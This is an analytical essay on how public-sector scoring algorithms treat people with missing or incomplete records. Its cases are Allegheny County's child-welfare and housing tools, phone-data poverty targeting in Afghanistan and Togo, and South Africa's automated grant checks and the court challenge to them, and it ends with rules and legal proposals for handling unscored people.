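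Suppose two sisters, aged 8 and 11, moved to Pittsburgh from Ohio last month. If nobody in their household has a county record, the screener decides without a score. If their uncle lives with them and once spent a week in the county jail, the tool calculates a score, although it has almost no data on the girls or their parents. If that score is 12 or lower, the rules described by Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) set the default to no investigation. The uncle's old record could therefore push the screener towards closing the case in a way that having no records would not.

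The lack of a score may also influence staff. The county's figures are for the first version of the tool, from December 2016 to November 2018, before it had a low-risk default.

| Score category | Referrals investigated | Investigated referrals accepted for services |
|---|---|---|
| No score | 23% | 29% |
| Low | 31% | 35% |
| Medium | 42% | 37% |
| High | 47% | 41% |
| "Mandatory" | 61% | 45% |

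Staff investigated unscored families least often, even less than those with low scores. The figures don't show why, but unscored reports may have contained milder allegations, or screeners may have taken a lack of history as a good sign. Some families without records clearly needed help, though. When staff did investigate an unscored family, they offered services in 29 percent of cases, not far below the 35 percent for families with low scores.

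### Two families with the same problem

A model that learns from past service use can treat a lack of history as a sign of low risk, even if every record in the database is correct. Suppose two mothers are recovering from the same addiction. One goes to a publicly funded clinic, while the other pays for a private clinic and hires a nanny. The model has learned from 2,000 earlier families, whose records show treatment only if it was publicly funded.

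| Earlier families | Number | Child later removed | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother had public treatment | 1,000 | 150 | 15% |
| Mother had private treatment | 100 | 15 | 15% |
| Mother needed no treatment | 900 | 27 | 3% |

The model can't separate the last two groups, because neither has any treatment on record. It assigns both groups their combined average, (15 + 27) ÷ 1,000, or 4.2 percent. The mother who used the public clinic gets a predicted risk of 15 percent and the other gets 4.2 percent, although their actual risk is the same.

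In Tucker's equation, the mistake is in X, where a zero stands for both "no addiction" and "no public record of addiction". β is correct because families without treatment on record do have an average risk of 4.2 percent, so a routine accuracy check would not detect the mistake. The second mother has a score, so she isn't excluded in Tucker's original sense, but the later definition covers the harm.

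The error could be even harder to find if private clinics and nannies rarely report the families they serve. Fewer children would then be removed from those families, and because of selective labels, the data would make the families look safer than they are.

Giest and Samuels describe a real case of low use being mistaken for low need. An American healthcare algorithm predicted the cost of patients' care as a stand-in for how ill they were. Less money had been spent on Black patients than on equally sick White patients, so the algorithm wrongly rated the Black patients as healthier. These patients had records, and the flaw was in the choice of outcome, Y. But an agency could make the same mistake with any service that some people find harder to get.

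### Eubanks's criticism of Allegheny County

Eubanks made the best-known argument of this kind in her 2018 book, *Automating Inequality*, and in the Scientific American article. The county's data mainly describe people who use public services. A wealthier parent can hire a nanny or see a private doctor about an addiction without either appearing in the county's database. Eubanks argues that the model therefore "confuses parenting while poor with poor parenting", so poor families get higher scores and more scrutiny, while abuse in professional households may go unnoticed.

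The county disputed Eubanks's account. In her published reply, Eubanks (2018) quotes Erin Dalton, who then ran the county's data analysis office, as saying "We definitely oversample the poor". Dalton added that the data could still help protect children.

The county and Eubanks also disagreed about whether receiving benefits raised a family's score. The county said that for 45 percent of families, receiving benefits was associated with a lower score than similar families had without them. Eubanks replied that benefits must then raise the score for the other 55 percent, but they may have made no difference to some of those families. The county's comparison also doesn't address her main objection, because it uses families with similar recorded histories, and those records don't include the private clinic or the nanny.

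Part of the dispute is now out of date. Vaithianathan and colleagues removed benefit records from the version the county introduced in late 2018, because the data no longer matched those used to build the model. They also dropped most details about mental health and addiction treatment, and added birth records, which should cover rich and poor families more evenly.

But the basic imbalance remained. The 2019 model still used jail, juvenile probation and child welfare records, as well as whether each person had ever used the county's behavioural health services and whether Medicaid had paid for the birth. A mother who went to a private clinic would still have had less on record than one who went to a public clinic.

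### When is it better to be missing?

How an empty record affects someone depends on what a high score leads to. In Allegheny County's housing system, a high score can get someone a home. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Housing Assessment (AHA) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2026) lists 1,167 supportive housing beds and 497 rapid rehousing beds as of January 2025, fewer than the number of homeless people eligible for long-term support.

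A missing record harms people more when places are scarce. Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, analyse systems that serve the highest-ranked group first and move down until the places run out. Suppose 100 people need housing, with 20 ranked as high priority, 30 as medium and 50 as low. If there are 40 places, they go to all 20 people in the high group, 20 of the 30 in the medium group, and nobody in the low group.

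A woman who belongs in the high group could end up in the low group if her shelter stays are recorded under another name. Her chance of housing would then fall from 100 percent to zero. With 100 places, the same error would not change her chance. If the agency reserved a fifth of the 40 places for the low group, she would have a 16 percent chance (8 ÷ 50).

A record can also count against someone because of how the system classifies it. In Knowledge at Wharton's *How Algorithms Worsen Inequality*, Eubanks describes a scoring system for homeless people that counts prison as housing. Someone who sleeps on the street is more likely to be arrested for everyday things like drinking a beer in public, and time in prison lowers their priority for a home.

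When a high score leads to an investigation, missing data may protect people instead. Tucker gives the example of US immigration authorities, which gather data to find people who are in the country illegally. Other people deliberately avoid leaving data. Tucker therefore limits a proposal for regulating algorithmic exclusion to predictions that would benefit the person concerned.

That limit is hard to apply when the same records can lead to either help or an investigation. Allegheny County also uses its data for Hello Baby, a voluntary programme for parents of newborns. A model selects roughly 5 percent of families, or about 650 a year, for intensive support. Eubanks worries that fear of a high score could drive parents away from public services. A mother who avoided a public clinic for this reason might be less likely to be investigated, but also less likely to be offered this support.

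Hello Baby reduces the disadvantage of going unscored by letting parents who opt out of the model still ask for help themselves, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Hello Baby Frequently Asked Questions* (2020).

Parents and children may also have opposite interests, since a missing record can spare the parents an unwelcome visit but leave a child in danger. The county reports that in half of the cases where abuse or neglect seriously injured or killed a child, nobody had ever made a referral about the family. A screening tool that runs only when somebody calls the hotline could not have scored those children. Almost 80 percent of the children who died from abuse or neglect between 2009 and 2016 were under three, too young to have much of a record of their own.

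Hello Baby is partly an attempt to reach such families before anyone calls. But by the county's own estimate, only 54 percent of the children later removed from home are in the model's top 5 percent. A nurse, a relative or the parents would have to bring the others to the county's attention.

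## How are unscored people counted, and how should an office treat them?

Allegheny County can count the children its Hello Baby model missed who were later removed from home, because they eventually appeared in the county's own records. That count can't include children in danger whom nobody ever reports.

Coverage is the share of a service's intended population that appears in the data its system scores. To calculate it, an office has to know how many people the service is meant for, but its database contains only the ones it has found. Counting the cases without a score doesn't help much, because that count also leaves out anyone who never reached the office.

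Low coverage adds to exclusion error, the share of people who should receive a benefit but whom the office doesn't select. Suppose 100 people in a town should get housing support. The database includes 80 of them, and the office selects 60 of those 80.

exclusion error = 1 − (coverage × share of covered people selected) = 1 − (0.80 × 0.75) = 40 percent

If the office checked only its own database, it would find that it had missed 20 of 80 people, or 25 percent. A perfect score would cut that figure to zero, but the 20 of the 100 people who aren't in the database would still get nothing.

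### Looking outside the database

The most direct way to count unscored people is to run a survey that finds people without using the database, for example by visiting randomly chosen homes. If the survey finds 400 people who should get the service and 300 of them are on file, coverage is 75 percent, give or take 4 points. But a survey can have the same gaps as the database. A phone survey can't reach people without phones, and a survey of home addresses leaves out women in refuges.

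An office can also match its records to a census, person by person, to see who is missing. This can show gaps in small districts or minority groups that a survey of 400 people would be too small to detect. But the matching depends on names, birth dates and addresses, so a spelling mistake can make someone who is on file look missing.

Censuses also miss people, and some countries don't have a recent one. Tucker cites official estimates that the 2020 US census undercounted Black Americans by 3.3 percent and renters by 1.5 percent. *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022) reports that only half of the poorest countries had completed a census in the previous ten years.

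Capture-recapture can estimate the size of a population from only two incomplete lists. Ecologists use it to count animals by catching and marking some, releasing them, and checking how many in a later catch have marks. An office can do the same with names. Suppose a city's homeless shelters list 800 people and a street clinic lists 500, with 200 on both.

The shelters know 200 of the clinic's 500 patients, or 40 percent. If the clinic's patients are typical of all homeless people in the city, the shelters' 800 people are also 40 percent of the total:

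estimated total = (800 × 500) ÷ 200 = 2,000 people

The two lists together contain 800 + 500 − 200 = 1,100 different people, so an estimated 900 are on neither. The shelter list covers 40 percent of the estimated total, and the two lists combined cover 55 percent.

This works only if the lists are independent, meaning that being on one doesn't change a person's chance of being on the other. Lists from real services often aren't independent. The three invented cities below would all produce the same two lists.

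| How people get onto the lists | True number | Shared names if the lists were independent | Actual shared names | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 2,000 | 200 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Shelters refer people to the clinic | 3,000 | 133 | 200 | 2,000 |
| The clinic looks for people who avoid shelters | 1,600 | 250 | 200 | 2,000 |

Referrals make the overlap too large and the estimate too low. The estimate is also too low if some people avoid all official services, and those are the people the office most wants to count. A clinic that looks for people the shelters miss makes the overlap too small and the estimate too high.

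Failed matches also make the estimate too high. If 40 of the 200 people on both lists gave the clinic a different name, the office would find only 160 matches and estimate 2,500 people. With a third list, perhaps from a soup kitchen, statisticians can estimate some of the links between lists, but they must still make an assumption about the people who appear on none.

### How large are the gaps?

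Many governments keep a social registry, a list of households that they use to decide who qualifies for help. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median registry covers 21 percent of households, with coverage ranging from under 1 percent in Belize to over 99 percent in Argentina.

These figures are shares of all households, not just those a programme is meant for, so they don't quite measure coverage in the sense used here. If a country wants to help its poorest fifth, a registry of 21 percent of households could include all of them or mostly other households. But a registry of under 1 percent of households will almost certainly miss most poor families.

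Even a small undercount matters when a government uses the data to share out something scarce. Early in the COVID-19 vaccination campaign, the US government allocated doses with an algorithm called Tiberius, which used population data from a 2018 Census Bureau survey. If that survey missed Black residents at the same rate as the 2020 census did, an area with 100,000 Black residents would have received doses for about 96,700.

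### Phone records and the poorest Afghan households

A government without a good registry can try to score people with data that someone else has already collected. In *Program Targeting with Machine Learning and Mobile Phone Data*, Aiken, Bedoya and colleagues (2022) tested whether phone records could identify the households that qualified for an Afghan anti-poverty programme. They also measured what happened to households without phones.

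The programme gave "ultra-poor" households a large package that included cash, training and a productive asset. To qualify, a household had to be ranked by villagers as among the poorest in their village and meet at least three of six criteria, such as having no adult man who earned an income. About 6 percent of households in the villages studied qualified.

The researchers had survey data on 2,814 households in 80 of the poorest villages in Balkh province, from late 2015 and early 2016. With the households' consent, they matched 535 of them to the records of one large phone company. From about 630,000 calls, texts and top-ups, they calculated 797 measures of how each household used its phone, such as the average length of a call. They trained a machine-learning model to predict from these measures which households were ultra-poor, and tested it on households left out of the training data.

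They compared the phone scores with two common ways of ranking poverty, an index of what a household owns and a measure of how much it consumes. The table gives each method's AUC, and random guessing would score 0.50.

| Ranking method | Only households with phone records | Phoneless households added | All households surveyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Consumption | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
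| Phone records, unscored households first | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| Phone records, unscored households last | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.48 |

Among households with phone records, the phone scores did almost as well as the surveys, and a combination of all three measures did best, with an AUC of 0.78. The middle column adds the 472 households without a phone and weights the data to match the villages, where 84 percent of households own one. Phone scores still came close to the other methods if the programme served phoneless households first, but the ranking was barely better than chance if it served them last.

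The order matters so much because not having a phone was a sign of poverty. Only 72 percent of ultra-poor households in the survey owned a phone, compared with 88 percent of the others. Serving phoneless households last therefore put ultra-poor households without a phone behind every household that had one, however well off.

The AUC covers every possible size of programme, but this one was small. In the middle column, it had places for about 5.5 percent of households, while 16 percent had no phone. If phoneless households were ranked first, a random selection of them would fill every place, and the phone scores would not affect who got help. If they were ranked last, none of them would get a place. The exclusion error would be almost the same, at 89 percent under the first rule and 88 percent under the second, but the two rules would help entirely different households.

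The 0.68 result therefore doesn't show that the phone scores would have worked well in a programme of this size that put phoneless households first. A fieldworker could have done the same job by asking who owned a phone and choosing names at random. Asset or consumption surveys wouldn't have done much better at this size, with exclusion errors of 90 and 85 percent respectively, so the ultra-poor were hard to identify by any of these methods.

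In the last column, most of the unscored households did own a phone, but its number didn't match the records from the one company that had supplied data. A missing score was therefore only weak evidence of poverty, and serving the unscored first no longer helped. An office that wants to give unscored people priority has to know why they have no score.

Aiken and colleagues add that people could hide their phones if they knew that households without phones got priority. They also judged every method against the programme's own selection, which isn't a perfect measure of need. Fewer than half of the ultra-poor households with phone records were among the poorest 27 percent by assets or by consumption.

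Phone data is attractive because it is cheap. The researchers estimate that screening a household costs about $2.20 with a village ranking and $4.00 with a survey, but almost nothing with phone records. A government could spend some of that saving on finding households without phones.

### Emergency payments in Togo

Togo used a similar method to pay people during the COVID-19 pandemic. Its Novissi programme began in April 2020 and sent people about $10 every two weeks through their phones. The government had no social registry and no time to build one, so it first used the voter register to select informal workers around the capital. For rural areas, it worked with researchers, using satellite images to choose the 100 poorest cantons (small districts) and phone records to choose the poorest phone users within them.

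The budget could cover 29 percent of people in those cantons. Aiken and colleagues found that the phone scores missed 53 percent of the poorest 29 percent. Paying everyone in the poorest prefectures, which are larger than cantons, would have missed 61 percent, and paying everyone in the poorest cantons would have missed 67 percent.

*Poverty Mapping* (2026), a review of research in this field, presents the Togo results as evidence that phone data can support fast aid where ordinary records are incomplete or out of date. That is fair for people with phones, but the survey behind these figures covered only phone subscribers. The 53 percent exclusion error therefore leaves out poor people without a phone, who couldn't receive the payments at all. If a fifth of the poorest people had no phone, targeting by phone scores would have missed all of them and 53 percent of the rest, making the true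 exclusion error about 62 percent.

Choosing people by district would also have missed people without phones, because the money was still sent by phone. The phone scores may therefore have been the best choice available, even though the programme missed more poor people than the published error suggests. *Phone Sharing and Cash Transfers in Togo* (2021) reports that applicants also needed a voter ID number, so someone with a phone but no voter registration could be missed too.

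Phone scores also go out of date. Someone who lost their job last month may still look well off in last year's phone records. When the researchers used a model or phone records that were about 18 months old, the share of payments going to the intended people fell by 10 to 14 percent, almost as much as phone scores had improved on choosing by district.

### Automatic checks in South Africa

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 a month, about $23, to adults aged 18 to 59 with little or no income. It began in May 2020 as pandemic relief. From April 2022, people could apply only online, and the social security agency checked their claims automatically against government databases and bank records.

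The bank check added up the month's deposits, whatever they were for, and refused anyone with more than R624. If a woman's brother sent her R700 for their mother's medicine, the check would count it as income. The databases included tax, unemployment insurance and student aid records, and some still listed people who had left those systems. South Africa excluded some people because they couldn't get into the system and others because an old record was wrong about them.

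The government estimated that about 18.3 million people in the age group had incomes below the limit. In March 2023, 14 million applied and the agency approved 8.3 million. Even if everyone it approved was eligible, 10 million people, or 55 percent of those eligible, went without the grant. At least 4.3 million of them can't have applied, so a review of rejected claims would not have found them.

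The number of people the checks wrongly refused is harder to determine. The Institute for Economic Justice and #PayTheGrants, both campaigning organisations, challenged the rules in court. They cited a 2021 report by university researchers and a Treasury team, which suggested that 35 percent of eligible claimants, about 4.5 million people, were wrongly rejected. The report inferred this from the age of the unemployment data and how often people change jobs, not from investigating rejected claims.

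*SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that, when the case reached that court, the organisations put the database error rate at 33 percent and said that 99 percent of appeals against refusals had failed. These failures may not mean that most refusals were correct, because the rules barred people from giving new evidence on appeal, so someone with an outdated record could not prove it was wrong. The government's lawyers conceded in the High Court that this form of appeal was too narrow.

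The North Gauteng High Court struck down much of the system in January 2025, in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*. The court accepted that the government needs safeguards against fraud, but found these unreasonable and unfair. It declared the database and bank checks invalid, and ordered the government to let people apply at the agency's offices and give new evidence on appeal. It also ruled that "income" means regular income from work, business or investments, so the brother's R700 wouldn't count.

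The regulation lists only two other ways to check someone's means, a declaration by the applicant and a questionnaire. These would wrongly refuse fewer people but make it easier to get the grant by lying. The Treasury argued that no other method was as reliable as the bank check.

The court heard the government's appeal on 25 August 2026. Damons reported in *South Africa* (2026) that one judge asked why people "without the means to even buy a cellphone" couldn't get help at an office. The government's lawyers pointed to self-help kiosks, call centres and outreach programmes. They acknowledged that outdated databases could wrongly exclude people, but said that replacing automatic checks with human ones for about 15 million people would cause "administrative paralysis".

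The concern about scale is reasonable, because spending ten minutes on each of the 5.7 million applications that were not approved in March 2023 would have taken officials 950,000 hours, or a month's work for more than 6,000 full-time staff. But the High Court ordered an office option only as an addition to the online form. The agency could also limit human checks to disputed refusals, or to cases where the bank and the databases disagree.

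*Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026) reports that the appeal court had still not ruled as of 25 November 2026. About 8 million people were receiving the grant, which the government has extended to March 2028. A permanent replacement is on hold until the court rules.

Although the checks were simple, the case also matters outside South Africa. The legal scholar Mark Gaffley argues in Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) that automated decisions are not inherently unlawful but need monitoring, and that AI systems could create the same risks.

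### Five ways to treat an unscored person

An office that counts the people it can't score still has to decide how to treat them when they apply. It can serve them last, serve them first, estimate their scores, draw lots or ask staff to assess them.

Suppose 1,000 people apply for 200 places in a support programme, and the office can score 900 of them but not the other 100. Sixty percent of the 100 people with high scores are in urgent need, as are 30 percent of the 300 with medium scores and 10 percent of the 500 with low scores. The table shows how many people in urgent need would get a place under each rule.

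| Rule for the 100 unscored people | If half of them are in urgent need | If a tenth of them are |
|---|---|---|
| Serve them last | 90 | 90 |
| Serve them first | 110 | 70 |
| Give them the average score | 90 | 90 |
| Draw lots among them for 20 places | 94 | 86 |
| Have staff assess them | 115 | 90 |

Serving unscored people last leaves all of them without a place, though it looks safe because the total never changes. If half of them are in urgent need, the office turns away those 50 people while serving 70 people with medium scores who are not in urgent need. An office may follow this rule without choosing it, for example if its software enters a zero for missing data.

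Serving unscored people first is better only if they are needier than the people they replace. This was true of households without phones in Afghanistan, but not of households whose phone company hadn't shared its data. If the system selects people for investigation rather than help, putting unscored people first would mean investigating families merely because they had no record.

Giving every unscored person an average score has the same effect here as serving them last. About 22 percent of the scored people are in urgent need, so an average score ranks the unscored below the medium group, and the places run out before their turn. A better estimate would use any information the office has about each person, such as their age or neighbourhood.

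Drawing lots gives each unscored person the same chance of a place, in this case 20 percent, and the office doesn't have to guess who needs help. If the office records how many of the 20 people it picks turn out to be in urgent need, it can use that count to adjust the number of places next year. But some people with little need will get a place while others in crisis will not, which may be hard to defend when the office could have told them apart by interviewing them.

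The last row is the best in the table because of the optimistic assumption that staff recognise 80 percent of the unscored people in urgent need, wrongly pick 20 percent of the rest, and give everyone they pick a place. If half of the unscored people were in urgent need but staff picked only 10 of those 50, along with 10 others, the total would fall from 115 to 94, no better than drawing lots.

The office can choose more sensibly if it first interviews a random sample of unscored people. If it interviews 50 of the 100 and finds 25 in urgent need, the true share is probably between 40 and 60 percent. That estimate is precise enough to rule out serving them last, and getting it takes much less work than assessing every applicant.

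### How do staff read a blank score?

Sending unscored cases to a person works only if that person doesn't treat the missing score as information about the case. There is very little evidence on whether reviewers do this. Allegheny County's screeners investigated unscored families least often, but the county's figures don't show whether the missing score influenced their decisions.

The cockpit experiment gives another reason for concern, since students often missed events that their aid had not announced. The comparison is imperfect because when that aid was silent, usually nothing was wrong. The Dane County trial can't settle the question either. The judge got no printout in odd-numbered cases, so a missing printout was unrelated to the defendant, whereas a missing score in a child-protection case may mean that a family has just arrived.

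An agency could run a simple test of how screeners treat a missing score. It would give them the same practice report with one of three displays, chosen at random: a low score, a blank, or the words "not enough records to calculate a score". If staff treated the blank like the low score but investigated more often when they saw the explanation, adding that line would reduce the problem. If the explanation made no difference, the agency might need a rule that staff ask about a family's history elsewhere before they close an unscored case.

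### Should the law name exclusion?

Existing law can sometimes protect people whom a system leaves out. The South African court relied on constitutional rights to equality and social assistance, and didn't need a special rule about algorithms. But laws and bills on AI mostly deal with the quality of a system's output, so an audit under them could miss people for whom the system produces no output.

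Tucker proposed in 2025 that such laws treat exclusion as a harm as important as bias. A 2023 US Senate bill, for example, would have made federal agencies report on their efforts to reduce "bias, discrimination, and other harms" from algorithms. Tucker would add "exclusion" to that list and require audits to identify who lacks the data an algorithm needs. For the EU's AI Act, Tucker would include missing data and missing outputs in risk assessments and in human overseers' checks.

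The proposal leaves open what an office should do after it finds that it has excluded people. For credit reports, Tucker suggests telling applicants what data the algorithm lacked. US credit scores usually include mortgage payments but not rent, so ten years of on-time rent may not count toward a tenant's score. A benefit office could similarly list the records it looked for and did not find.

A duty to reduce missing data could threaten privacy by encouraging governments to collect more. Tucker would exempt people who have deliberately avoided leaving data. That is reasonable, but an office can't tell from a blank field why the data is missing. And if a mother avoids a public clinic because she fears a high score, her choice may not justify overlooking her. An anonymous survey would let an office measure the gap in its data without adding anyone to its database.

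Tucker expects the cost to be modest, because the proposal requires documentation rather than new data, and software can easily detect a missing input. This is true for people who have a file with some empty fields. If a person has no file, software can't detect the gap, and the office would need a survey or a second list to learn that they exist. An audit that only checks for missing inputs would therefore miss the people whom the system excludes most completely.

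Collecting missing data can cost more than identifying what is missing. Tucker notes that one company charges tenants $5 a month to report their rent to credit agencies, and that forcing landlords to report it could push up rents. Nobody knows how much more accurate the rent data would make the scores.

The proposal could also lead organisations to score everyone, however little data they have, because that is the easiest way to comply if regulators count missing outputs. Tucker replies that auditors can at least examine a bad score, whereas an organisation that returns nothing can escape rules about the quality of its output.

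That reply is more convincing for auditors than for frontline staff, who may not notice that a score is based on an empty file. A law could reduce the risk by making agencies report both how many people got no score and how many scores are based on almost no data. Without the second figure, an agency could replace every blank with a zero and appear to have solved the problem.
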